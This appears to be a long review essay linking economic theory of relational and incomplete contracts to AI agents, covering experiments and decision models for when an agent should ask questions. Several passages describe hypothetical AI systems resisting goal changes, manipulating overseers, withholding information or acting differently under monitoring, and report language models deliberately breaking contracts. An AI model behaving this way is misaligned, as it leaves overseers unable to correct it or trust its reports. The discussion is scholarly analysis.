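With a contractor, the buyer might promise 70 for good work and 30 for poor work. If either side breaks the agreement, they have to bargain over the price. In the model they settle halfway between the product's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere, which is 60 for good work and 40 for poor work. Breaking the agreement therefore gains the buyer only 10 when the work is good, and the contractor only 10 when it is poor. The combined temptation is 20, half of what it was with an employee.

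The comparison can also go the other way. If the price elsewhere swings between 5 and 55 regardless of quality, the combined temptation with a contractor rises to 45, because the bargained price is sometimes far from the promised one. A contractor may also put effort into making the product attractive to other buyers purely to strengthen its bargaining position. Baker and colleagues conclude that a firm may bring work in-house or leave it outside because that arrangement makes a particular promise easier to keep.

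Whoever owns the asset, the combined temptation must not exceed

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\bigl(S^{R} - S^{F}\bigr)$$

where $S^{R}$ is what the two sides earn together per period under the informal agreement, and $S^{F}$ is what they would earn together without it, under whichever form of ownership then suits them best. If they earn 30 together with the agreement and 20 without it, the relationship is worth 10, and at $\delta = 0.9$ it withstands a combined temptation of 90. If the alternative improves to 28, it withstands only 18. A fairly good alternative can thus make a better arrangement impossible.

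Only the combined figure matters, because the partners can adjust the fixed part of the payment until neither side wants to leave. In 2003, Jonathan Levin showed that the best informal contract can often be the same simple pay plan in every period. The value of the relationship limits the gap between the highest and lowest payments, so the plan that motivates an agent most makes that gap as large as possible, with one payment for results above a threshold and a lower one for results below it.

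Levin also considered work that only the principal can judge. A principal who saves money by calling the work poor has a reason to lie about it. In the best contract, she therefore ends the relationship after poor performance, and her judgment is believable because she also loses when the relationship ends. A user who stops using an AI tool after a bad result applies the same blunt sanction, though the tool's developer, not the tool, loses the income.

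These models are mainly about effort and payment. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002) emphasizes adaptation, or how a relationship helps partners adjust to events as they happen. Adapting this way is closer to filling a gap in an instruction, and it depends on the partners agreeing about what the adjustment should be.

### Knowing what the promise was

The condition for self-enforcement compares the payoffs from cooperating, cheating and punishing, which assumes that both sides know which actions count as each. Gibbons and Henderson think this assumption is often unrealistic, especially early in a relationship. They distinguish *credibility*, whether others will believe a promise, from *clarity*, whether others will understand it. Two patient partners who are willing to cooperate can still fail because they have different ideas of what cooperation requires.

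Clarity usually takes time to develop, even if a partner might become credible overnight. Gibbons has since taken up the economist Oliver Williamson's remark, made in a 2002 conversation, that relational contracts are "deals that start when you sign them."

Gibbons and Henderson describe an example very close to an AI agent's clarifying question. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a possible problem can pull a rope called the *andon cord* to alert a supervisor. If the supervisor can't resolve the problem, the whole line may stop, at great cost. Nobody can list in advance which problems justify pulling the cord, so workers and supervisors have to develop a shared understanding of when to pull it and what should happen when someone pulls it for no good reason.

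Gibbons and Henderson use the term *task knowledge* for knowing what each side is supposed to do. The partners also need *relational knowledge*, which covers how each could cheat or punish the other, and what each would gain or lose by it. A worker might never pull the cord for fear of punishment, or might pull it to get a rest. A supervisor might punish even justified pulls, or take the cord away. AI agents and their users can have similar problems. An agent might never ask, or ask about everything, and a user tired of being asked might switch off the approval prompts.

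Misunderstanding and cheating can look the same. The drug company Merck wanted its scientists to behave almost like academics, while still producing knowledge that would lead to new drugs. Suppose one of them publishes widely in an important new field and her research budget stays the same. Her manager may be breaking a promise, or may reasonably be holding the budget flat because her laboratory has found no plausible drug. If she can't tell which, the lack of clarity also makes the manager's promises less credible.

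Gibbons and Henderson hypothesize that good management practices spread slowly because informal promises need a great deal of shared knowledge. Rival car makers struggled for years to copy Toyota despite more than 300 books about it. Their three main examples, Toyota, Merck and the welding company Lincoln Electric, are successful firms that they chose as illustrations. The examples make the need for shared knowledge plausible, but they can't show how much of the delay it caused and how much came from other obstacles.

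### Writing down principles for the cases nobody foresaw

Hadfield and Bozovic's innovative firms dealt with the clarity problem by going back to detailed written terms. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2024) propose writing down general principles as well, and using them when something happens that the terms don't cover. Their contracts name six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means looking for a proportionate division of gains and burdens.

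They argue that most people already care about such norms, and that putting them in a formal contract makes people give them more weight. Their model shows what that could achieve. An unforeseen event makes a job harder for the seller, and the buyer can make a full concession, a partial one or none. A full concession would cost the buyer $k$ and save the seller a larger amount $g$. Each side decides what would be fair by putting a weight $\lambda$ on the other side's payoff. The buyer then concedes a fraction $\gamma_B$, while the seller thinks that a larger fraction $\gamma_S$ was due. As in Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, a seller who feels short-changed cooperates less, which costs the buyer a fraction $\theta$ of the shortfall. The total loss is

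$$L = (1-\gamma_B)(g-k) + \theta\,(\gamma_S-\gamma_B)\,g$$

The first part is the benefit lost because the buyer conceded too little, and the second is the damage from resentment.

Suppose a full concession costs the buyer 50 and saves the seller 100, with $\theta = 0.4$. If neither side puts any weight on the other's payoff, the buyer concedes nothing and the seller expects a full concession, so the loss is 50 + 40 = 90. If each puts a weight of one third on the other's payoff, then for one plausible form of their preferences ($\rho = 1/2$ in Frydlinger and Hart's notation), the buyer concedes a third and the seller thinks eight ninths would have been fair. They still disagree, but over a narrower range, and the loss falls to about 56.

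In standard theory, none of this would be necessary, because the seller could pay the buyer to make the concession. Frydlinger and Hart rule out such payments, arguing that people resent paying for something they think they are already owed.

Their main case is a contract between the health authority on Vancouver Island in Canada and a group of hospital doctors. As fewer family doctors treated their own patients in hospital, the hospital doctors' workload grew, but the authority did not fund more staff. Some doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' privileges. The two sides signed a contract with guiding principles in 2018. When Covid-19 arrived, the number of patients fell by 60%, although those who remained were sicker. The contract had no clause for a pandemic, so the doctors relied on its principles.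 They reorganised their schedules and accepted fewer paid hours while keeping every doctor employed.

Participants told Frydlinger and Hart that the principles were central to the improvement and that they discussed them before every meeting. But the new approach also included a shared vision, face-to-face workshops and regular meetings, any of which could have helped. Frydlinger helped develop the approach and advises firms on it, though he was not involved in this case. He and Hart acknowledge that they can't tell how the earlier dispute would have gone under the new contract. They also note that the discussions needed to agree on the principles are costly, which is presumably why simpler deals do without them.

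The part about resentment does not apply to an AI agent, but a written principle such as "Prefer a late report to one with unchecked figures" could still add clarity. However, the principle only informs the agent, whereas the principles in Frydlinger and Hart's model work by increasing the regard that two people already have, to some degree, for each other.

### A business partner and an AI agent compared

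The manufacturers Macaulay studied could leave terms open because they wanted repeat orders, knew each other and shared the customs of their trade. In economic theory, it also matters what each partner knows and whether it can refuse. An AI agent meets some of these conditions, and its developer, the company that trains and sells it, meets others.

| Condition | Business partner | AI agent | The agent's developer |
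|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in future dealings | Wants the next order | Usually earns nothing from the next task | Earns subscriptions and usage fees |
| Memory of past dealings | Has staff and files | Has only what the software stores and supplies | May keep usage records |
| Power to refuse or bargain | Can decline or ask for better terms | Can decline, but doesn't bargain over pay | Sets prices and terms of use |
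| Private information | Knows its own costs and other offers | May have taken steps that the user never sees | Knows how it trained and tested the agent |
| Exposure to sanctions | Can lose orders, its good name or a lawsuit | Loses no income when a user stops it | Can lose customers, its good name or a lawsuit |
| Shared custom | Picks it up in the trade | Picks it up from training data and instructions | Chooses defaults for many kinds of user |

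An agent that gains nothing from future dealings has a relationship value of zero. Multiplying zero by $\delta/(1-\delta)$ gives zero however patient the agent is, so the condition for self-enforcement holds only if the agent is not tempted to depart from what the user wants. Whether it is tempted depends on how the developer built it. In Gibbons and Henderson's terms, the user has no assurance and must rely on something more like trust in the agent's character.

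A stored record of past sessions would let an agent apply the answers that a user gave last month, which helps with clarity, but it would not by itself give the agent anything to lose. Gibbons and Henderson describe a case in which many parties meet at random and each knows only its own past dealings. Cooperation is unlikely there because cheats rarely meet their victims again. An agent that starts every session afresh has even less information, since it keeps no record even of its own dealings.

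The developer does have something to lose, and the condition can be applied to it directly. Suppose it makes a profit of 10 a month from each customer and has a $\delta$ of 0.9. If only the customer it lets down would leave, it resists temptations worth up to 90. If a thousand others would hear about it and leave too, that limit rises to about 90,000. So a developer has good reason to avoid failures that become public, and much less reason to avoid a small misreading that one user notices and nobody else hears about. Gaps in everyday instructions mostly lead to the second kind of failure.

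The developer's incentives also take time to affect the agent's behaviour. A human supplier who regrets how they handled one order can handle the next one differently. A developer can change an agent's behaviour through new training or new default instructions, but it takes no part in individual decisions, such as whether the agent asks about a particular file.

Baker and colleagues' point about ownership also applies to the notes an agent may build up over many months on how a user likes things done. If the user can take those notes to a competing product, she can credibly threaten to leave. If the notes stay with the developer, she would have to start again elsewhere. The developer, rather than the agent, could then engage in ordinary hold-up, raising its price by up to the cost of starting again.

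Private information complicates relational contracts even between people. Halac, in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), studied a principal who alone knows how good her alternatives to the relationship are. If she sets the terms, she wants the agent to think her alternatives are poor. An agent who believes the principal needs the relationship will work hard for a large promised bonus, which she can then refuse to pay. If the agent sets the terms, the principal instead makes her alternatives sound better than they are to keep more of the gains.

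A user has no such reason to mislead an AI agent, because she doesn't owe it a bonus. The serious information problem is what the user can't see. Stanczak and colleagues point out that she sees a model's output but not how the model arrived at it. A supplier can also hide how it made a part, but the buyer can often measure the part. When an agent reports that it has reconciled two sets of accounts, the user may be unable to check this without redoing the work.

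The AI agent does best on custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people are willing to sign incomplete contracts because both sides know that the same outside norms will fill the gaps. These norms protect the box carrier as well as her employer, since she can expect not to be held responsible for finishing the job if he locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could write all such norms into a machine, because norms vary so much between groups and situations. They conjecture that an aligned system must be able to look outside its own reward and work out which norms apply.

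Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that language models have acquired much of this ability for commercial terms. It can still fail when the agent lacks information about which community it is working in. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is prohibited. Partners in a trade also know that they both know its customs, whereas a user can't be sure which customs an agent has learned, so she may write out terms that she wouldn't write for a colleague.

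### If the agent has no interests, and if it acts as though it had

On one view, most of the missing conditions don't matter for an AI agent. Firms need the prospect of repeat business because each has its own interests, which can lead it to depart from the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that an AI agent and its designer share the same goal in principle, because the designer sets it. Such an agent would have nothing to gain by cheating and no reason to demand better terms halfway through a job. The user could then change her instructions as often as she liked without paying for each change, which no human contractor would allow. The only remaining problem would be making her instructions clear, and questions are a good way to do that.

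That view depends on the agent having the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system *weakly strategic* when the reward it was given differs from what people want, so it earns reward at their expense. Such a system doesn't need to plot or understand that it is in a contest. They call a system *strongly strategic* if it could rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people to protect its goal, a possibility they treat as much more speculative.

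Human incentives illustrate the effect that weakly strategic behaviour might have on questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that their cars need repairs.

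Suppose a developer trains an agent mainly on whether it completes tasks. Asking a question delays completion, and in some training set-ups it may end the attempt. The agent could learn to guess even when the user would have preferred a question. Strongly rewarding the measured part of a job crowds out the unmeasured part, so the remedy, following Holmström and Milgrom, might be to reward completion less strongly as well as to reward good questions.

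Another standard remedy for poor incentives in economics is to sell the business to the agent. A manager who owns the firm bears the full consequences of her decisions, so she needs no bonus. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say, this would mean giving it the true human objective. They suggest going part of the way by including broader consequences in the reward. An agent that answers customers' emails might be scored on whether customers stay as well as on how many emails it answers. The full remedy isn't available when instructions are incomplete, because it requires the developer to write down the whole objective.

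Renegotiation is the clearest example of what a strategic agent would change. Suppose a builder has agreed to put up a wall for a profit of 20, and the owner then decides she wants a fence instead. The builder can insist on the wall, so the owner has to offer him a profit of at least 20 on the fence. For a strongly strategic AI system, the original reward would play the part of the old contract. To get the system to accept a new goal, its designers might have to make that goal score at least as well for it as the old one.

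Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that such a system would have a reason to prepare for the change by positioning itself to extract more. Designers should therefore consider later changes when they write the first reward. Researchers who had studied this problem were not optimistic about designing a powerful system that would neither resist a change nor manipulate the people making it, although a system uncertain about its goal may have a reason to welcome correction. Present-day assistants generally follow changed instructions without bargaining, so this problem limits how far the comparison with contractors applies to future systems more than it affects users now.

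### Whether a question is a sign of good intentions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek input might signal good alignment, an idea that comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In Spence's model, employers can't see ability, but they can offer higher pay to people with a qualification. This separates able workers from less able ones as long as the qualification is sufficiently harder for the less able to get, even if studying teaches nobody anything.

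Submitting a decision to a person for approval could play the same role for an AI system, because the person may overrule it. Suppose a user gives more freedom to any agent that submits its decisions, and the agent values this freedom at 5. A well-aligned agent expects to lose 1 by submitting, since the user would rarely want anything different, while a badly aligned agent expects to lose 10. Only the well-aligned agent gains by submitting, so the user can treat a submission as evidence of good alignment.

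The separation fails if the agent can submit only the decisions on which it already agrees with the user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that a workable design would have to respond to the substance of the decisions. For example, the user or a separate program could pick some of the decisions that the agent has to explain.

Two further differences from Spence's model make questions from current agents weak evidence about the agents themselves. A student puts their own effort into studying, whereas an agent's question mostly takes up the user's time. A developer can also train an agent to ask often, for instance because users find it reassuring, and the number of questions then reflects the training more than any sacrifice the agent chose to make. Questions are still useful for the information they obtain.

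### What the person in charge needs to know

Review gives a user formal authority over an agent, but the user also needs enough information to exercise it. In the model by Aghion and Tirole that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, a manager who acquires such information can weaken an employee's incentive to investigate a project. Suppose the employee would gain 10 if her preferred version went ahead. If her manager knows too little to overrule her, investigating can earn her the full 10. If there is an 80% chance that the manager will know enough to choose something else, her expected gain is only 2, and she may not bother. A manager can therefore sometimes get better work from an employee by staying uninformed, which makes a promise not to interfere believable.

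An agent with no preferences about the outcome would investigate just as thoroughly for a user who read every line as for one who read nothing. The user could therefore learn as much as she liked without reducing its effort, which is an advantage over delegating to a person.

A strategic agent, on the other hand, could respond to what it believes the user knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such a system would consider how likely people are to intervene and whether they know enough to do so, which gives it a reason to withhold information they would need. They ask whether people could have information about a system's performance that the system ignores. An activity log that the agent can't edit is a partial solution, because it lets the user check what the agent did without relying on the agent's account. But the user still has to read the log, and an agent that knew about it might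 behave differently as a result.

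## Laboratory experiments: trust and renegotiation among people and between language models

Firms with long-standing partners differ from firms with new ones in ways that field data rarely capture, which was a problem in studying the Kenyan rose exporters. In a laboratory, researchers can decide which promises are binding and whether partners can find each other again, then observe what people do when their own money is at stake. They have recently begun to run similar games with language models.

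### Repeated dealing in a small market

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) ran a 15-period labour market in which students in Zurich played seven firms and ten workers. In each period a firm could hire one worker by offering a wage and naming the effort it wanted, on a scale from 1 to 10. It could make the offer publicly or to one particular worker, and it paid the agreed wage whatever effort the worker then chose. Full effort was worth 100 points to the firm and cost the worker 18. The researchers described the market to the students as buying and selling goods, so that ideas about real jobs would not influence them.

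They ran three versions of the experiment. In the *enforced* version, workers had to deliver the effort they had agreed to, as if a court enforced every contract perfectly. In the *identifiable* version, workers chose how much effort to deliver, but everyone kept the same ID number, so a firm could go back to a worker who had done well. In the *anonymous* version, workers also chose their effort, but everyone got a new random number each period, so nobody could recognise a former partner. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) reprints the results, which are averages per trade.

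| | Enforced | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1 to 10) | 9.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Wage | 33.3 | 40.1 | 24.3 |
| Firm's earnings | 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Worker's earnings | 17 | 29 | 21 |
| Share of trades that were one-offs | 89% | 38% | 92% |
| Share of trades in partnerships of six or more periods | 4% | 45% | 0% |

The identifiable and anonymous versions differed only in whether partners could recognise each other, so repeated dealing explains the rise in effort from 3.3 to 6.9. Partners could also recognise each other in the enforced version, but they rarely stayed together. People formed lasting partnerships when they had no other way to secure good work, which suggests that liking familiar partners was not their main reason.

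Firm and worker together earned 77 points per trade with enforcement, 58 when they could build a relationship and 30 when they were anonymous. Repeated dealing therefore recovered about three fifths of the points lost without enforcement. In these relationships the firm earned less than half of what it did with enforcement, because it paid a higher wage for less effort, while the worker did better than under an enforced contract.

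These results are hard to explain if everyone cares only about money. All the students knew that the market would close after period 15, so a selfish worker would do the minimum in that period. Firms would expect this and offer a low wage, so workers would have nothing to lose by shirking in period 14, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Brown and colleagues suggest that some workers were fair-minded and that selfish ones imitated them for as long as a good reputation was profitable. Consistent with this, effort in the identifiable version dropped near the end. Effort did not drop in the anonymous version, where workers still put in about one extra unit of effort for every 10 points of additional wage.

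In the 2011 follow-up, Brown and colleagues reversed the shortage, with ten firms competing for seven workers. A worker who shirked could now easily find another job, which in theory weakens a relationship. Long partnerships made up 23% of trades, compared with 45% before, but this share varied so much between sessions that the difference could be chance. Workers accepted 72% of offers to renew, down from 98%. Yet average effort hardly changed, at 6.7. Competition had pushed the average wage up to 54.2, and Brown and colleagues think that fair-minded workers repaid the higher wage with more effort, which offset the weaker threat of losing the job.

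A firm in this market could say exactly what it wanted with a single number and could see what it got. It lacked only a way to enforce the agreement. In Gibbons and Henderson's terms, the experiment tested credibility in a setting where clarity was already assured. A user who tells an AI agent to tidy an inbox usually has a different problem, which is mostly a lack of clarity. The clarity of the firms' requests may also explain why successful partnerships in the experiment had high effort from the first period, when real ones often take years to develop.

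### What flexible terms cost

A contract can deliberately leave room for adjustment. Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that this flexibility has a drawback, because a contract acts as a *reference point* for what each side feels entitled to. Both sides expect a fixed price if the contract sets one, but if it gives a range, the seller tends to hope for the top and the buyer for the bottom, so at least one of them will be disappointed.

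Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the idea in an experiment published in 2011. Buyers entered into either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one with a price range before anyone knew what the job would cost the seller. Once the cost was known, a buyer with a flexible contract chose a price within the range. The seller then decided whether to deliver normal or slightly lower quality. Lowering the quality cost the seller a little money, so a seller who cared only about profit would never do it. Yet sellers lowered quality much more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones.

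An invented example shows how this can outweigh the benefit of flexibility. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the buyer and normally costs the seller 30, but one time in five it costs 70. At a fixed price of 50, the seller refuses the expensive jobs. Each refusal loses the two sides a gain of 30, which averages to 6 per deal. A price range that goes up to 80 saves those jobs. But a disappointed seller may do work that is worth 40 less to the buyer, and the range is better only if this happens in fewer than 15% of deals.

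Both partners in the example want to trade, and neither breaks the contract. The loss occurs because they had reasonable but different expectations of how the other would use the discretion the contract allows.

Whether a contract serves as a reference point also depends on how its terms were set. In the 2011 experiment, sellers competed for the contract, so a market set its terms. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, reports that the contract no longer served as a reference point when the parties set its terms without competition. People apparently see a market price as legitimate in a way that other prices aren't. AI agents don't bid to answer a user's prompt, so even if an agent had feelings of entitlement, these results would be an uncertain guide to them.

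The user can still be disappointed even if the agent feels no resentment. Someone who asks for a report of "5 to 15 pages" may be hoping for 15 but get five, which meets her request.

### Protecting an investment between people

Hold-up is another danger of renegotiation. Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz studied it in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game with the same strategic structure.

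Adapting a product to one buyer costs the seller 8 and raises the product's value to that buyer from 10 to 22, for a net gain of 4. The adaptation is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the product, but no court can check. If the buyer sets the price afterwards, it can offer 1 and the seller will accept, because losing 7 is better than losing 8. A seller who expects this won't adapt the product.

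An option can solve the problem. Suppose the buyer has the right to buy at 15 and no sale is allowed on other terms. The buyer will pay 15 for something worth 22 but not for something worth 10, so the seller has to adapt to make the sale, and earns 7 by doing so. If the buyer may let the option lapse and then name its own price, the option in theory no longer protects the seller, because the buyer can still offer 1.

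People didn't behave as the theory predicts. Without a contract, 41.5% of sellers invested, although a purely profit-seeking seller never would. With the strict option, 90.9% invested. With the renegotiable option, 67.2% did, even though the buyer was as free to set a low price as with no contract. Between 53 and 64 pairs played each version, and each pair played once.

Ordinary fairness could explain why some sellers invested without a contract, but it should have had the same effect under the renegotiable option. Hoppe and Schmitz therefore think that the option price of 15 acted as a reference point. A buyer who offered 1 after signing a contract that mentioned 15 would break no rule, but both sides would know that the contract had led the seller to expect far more. This explanation does not fit well with Fehr and colleagues' later finding, because the experimenters, not competition, set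 the price of 15.

So the same sense of entitlement may have opposite effects. It made flexible terms more expensive in the pricing experiment, because sellers punished buyers who disappointed them, but it made a weak contract more useful in the hold-up experiment.

### The same game between two language models

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the buyer and the seller. They told each model which company it represented, instructed it to maximise that company's profit, and gave it the full rules, including that the two companies would never meet again. They wrote 96 business scenarios, such as the sale of a water treatment unit adapted to one aquarium's pipes, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Three pairings of the models played every scenario under five sets of terms, for a total of 1,440 games.

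| Terms | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs that invested | Model pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Buyer names a price, with 15 mentioned as a common but non-binding figure | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale goes through at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Strict option | Buyer may buy at 15; otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
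| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15 or name another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The models matched the theoretical prediction every time. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. One seller that declined to invest wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Under the fixed price, the buyers refused to sign, because a seller guaranteed 15 has no reason to adapt.

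The sellers' pessimism was justified. No seller had adapted the product under the renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues separately asked buyer models what they would offer for one already adapted. None offered more than $1,000, though the product was worth $22,000. Two models that followed the renegotiable contract exactly therefore gained a total of 10 per game, compared with 14 under the strict option.

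A second experiment of 1,152 games tested whether the instruction to maximise profit had produced this behaviour by itself. Half of the games left the instruction out, and the investment decisions were exactly the same. However, the rules still listed what each side would earn, and a model told only that it is a company's sales agent may reasonably assume it should earn as much as it can.

The models could also have been repeating a textbook answer, since hold-up is a standard topic in economics. Yao and colleagues checked this by changing the numbers. In one scenario, the option price was 10 and the product was already worth 14 without adaptation, so the buyer would buy it anyway and adapting would be a waste. All 48 sellers who faced numbers like these decided not to adapt, so they were responding to the payoffs rather than adapting whenever a contract contained an option.

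For a firm that sends an agent to deal with another firm's agent, the practical advice is to use an option that excludes renegotiation, at a price $K$ that satisfies

$$\max(L, c) < K < H$$

where $c$ is the cost of the investment, $L$ is the product's value to the buyer without it, and $H$ is its value with it. The price must be above $c$ so that the seller recovers its costs, above $L$ so that the buyer won't buy the unimproved product, and below $H$ so that it will buy the improved one.

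The parties must also be able to stick to the exclusion, which is harder outside the laboratory. If the seller hasn't adapted the product, it is still worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so both would gain by ignoring the clause and agreeing on a price of 5. A seller who expects this has less reason to adapt the product.

Yao and colleagues designed the game to isolate this danger, so it leaves out almost everything that makes renegotiation useful. No unforeseen event occurs, and the contract has no ambiguous term to clarify. The models couldn't talk and saw only each other's moves. In earlier experiments with people by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, promises and threats reduced the hold-up problem. A future relationship might also help, as it did in the Zurich market. The comparison with people is loose too, because Hoppe and Schmitz's subjects used a different interface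 and played for their own money.

### What models leave out and what they break

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* studies longer, messier deals in which gaps appear. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in ordinary language, with one model as customer and another as supplier. The supplier then had to buy ingredients and deliver meals over several weeks, and in the harder versions prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

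The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and their contracts were fairly efficient when nothing was uncertain. In one of the highly uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off on average. None of the contracts specified what should happen if a delivery fell short, such as letting the supplier substitute another dish or make up the shortfall the following week. Models added such clauses when the researchers prompted them to, but the clauses barely improved the chance that the supplier could fulfil the contract. So models can't be relied on to draft terms without gaps, and telling them to cover contingencies doesn't guarantee that they will cover them well.

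To test whether models keep agreements, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and had the models carry them out against simple programs in 4,860 games. Against programs that kept to the contract as long as the model did, GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer broke it first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As the supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 29% of games, Claude Opus 5 in 42% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program designed to comply broke the contract in about 3% of games, because events sometimes made compliance impossible.

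The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, done partly by a language model, classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. The gain from breaching was often modest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer left it about 6% better off than the compliant program.

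The models broke the contract far less often when the researchers added a sentence or two to their instructions. Telling them not to break the contract first, or telling them that the dealings would be repeated, cut the rate of breach to between 3% and 13%. Since a model has no income of its own to lose, mentioning repeated dealings may work by changing how the model interprets its task. Keeping to the contract lowered the models' earnings, and as suppliers they then earned much less than the compliant program.

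These agents could not renegotiate the deal or send a message after signing it. The purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed would have picked up the telephone when a delivery fell short. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models would settle such problems by talking, only that many of them broke the agreement when they couldn't talk.

### Acting against a counterpart and serving a user

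In both sets of games between models, each agent worked for one company and dealt with a party whose interests conflicted with that company's. If anything, the agents were serving their companies by taking as much as they could from the other side. An assistant that asks its own user a question is dealing with the party it works for, so the low prices and broken contracts in these games are not evidence that it would exploit that user.

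The results apply more directly when a user sends an agent to deal with someone else. People bring unwritten habits to a negotiation, such as reluctance to offer 1 for something worth 22, and those habits protected many of the sellers in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment. The language-model buyers in Yao and colleagues' experiment showed no such reluctance, even without an instruction to maximise profit. A business owner who wants an agent to treat a supplier she has used for ten years decently would be wise to include that in the instructions, although a human buyer in her firm would probably know it without being told.

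## Decision models: when an agent should ask, search, escalate or act

An agent can ask its user about anything her instructions left open, but each question takes some of her time. Decision theory offers a way to judge which questions are worth asking. The agent compares how well things would turn out, on average, if it acted now and if it got an answer first. The improvement from getting the answer is the *value of information*, and the agent should ask when that value outweighs the user's time.

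### A request with two readings

Suppose a user tells an agent to "put the new figures in the sales report". She may want an extra column, or she may want the new figures to replace last month's. Judging by her earlier reports, the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants a column. A wrong guess would take 60 minutes to fix, and a question would take five minutes. Guessing would lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance were 95%, guessing would lose only three minutes on average, and the agent should act.

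Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

$$pL > c$$

Here the dividing line is 5/60, so the agent should ask if it has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong.

This assumes that the user always knows the answer. She may be on a plane, or her manager may have wanted the report and never told her why. Suppose she can answer only 80% of the time, and the agent acts on its guess when she can't. The expected time lost by asking is then 5 + 0.2 × 18 = 8.6 minutes at odds of 70 to 30, and 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 minutes at 95 to 5. Both decisions stay the same, but the chance of error above which the agent should ask rises to a little over 10%. An agent with a 9% chance of being wrong should therefore ask a user who always has the answer, but not one who has it 80% of the time.

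Irreversible harm changes the answer much more. Suppose the report holds the only copy of last month's figures, and the user would give up 50 hours of work to avoid losing them. The agent is 95% sure that she wants them replaced. Going ahead now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 minutes, so the agent should ask. If she can answer only 80% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 35 minutes, 30 of which come from the times when she doesn't answer and the agent goes ahead anyway. If the agent instead waited until the next day when she didn't answer, losing 20 minutes to the delay, the expected loss would fall to nine minutes. The agent could also save a copy of the old figures first, which would make the mistake easy to undo, and it could then probably go ahead without asking.

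### Doing nothing, asking or acting

The value of information was already a standard idea in the 1960s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to a software assistant called LookOut, which learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When a user opened an email, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

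Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern he described, in which an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted action, and a wanted action is slightly better without a question first.

| LookOut's choice | User wants to schedule | User doesn't want to |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

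If $p$ is now the probability that she wants to schedule something, acting is worth $1.0p + 0.2(1-p)$ on average, and the values for the other two rows are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when $p$ is below 25%, asking when it is between 25% and about 86%, and acting when it is higher.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is a worse interruption, and lowering the window's value from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold for acting to 89%. If she is in a hurry, she loses more when the system fails to help, so the system should act at a lower probability.

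LookOut could also do part of a task. If it couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and let her choose. Similarly, an agent that is unsure how to finish a report can do the parts that would be the same under either reading of the request. Horvitz found that people wanted to spend more time on longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. He described a working design but did not report a trial of whether the thresholds left users better off.

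### Language models that estimate the value of a question

LookOut had to recognise only one kind of goal. A language model can handle many more, because it can list possible meanings of a request in ordinary words and estimate how likely each one is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that does this before each question. For every question on a short list, the model imagines the possible answers and works out what it would do after each. The net value of question $q$ is

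$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) \;-\; V(b) \;-\; c$$

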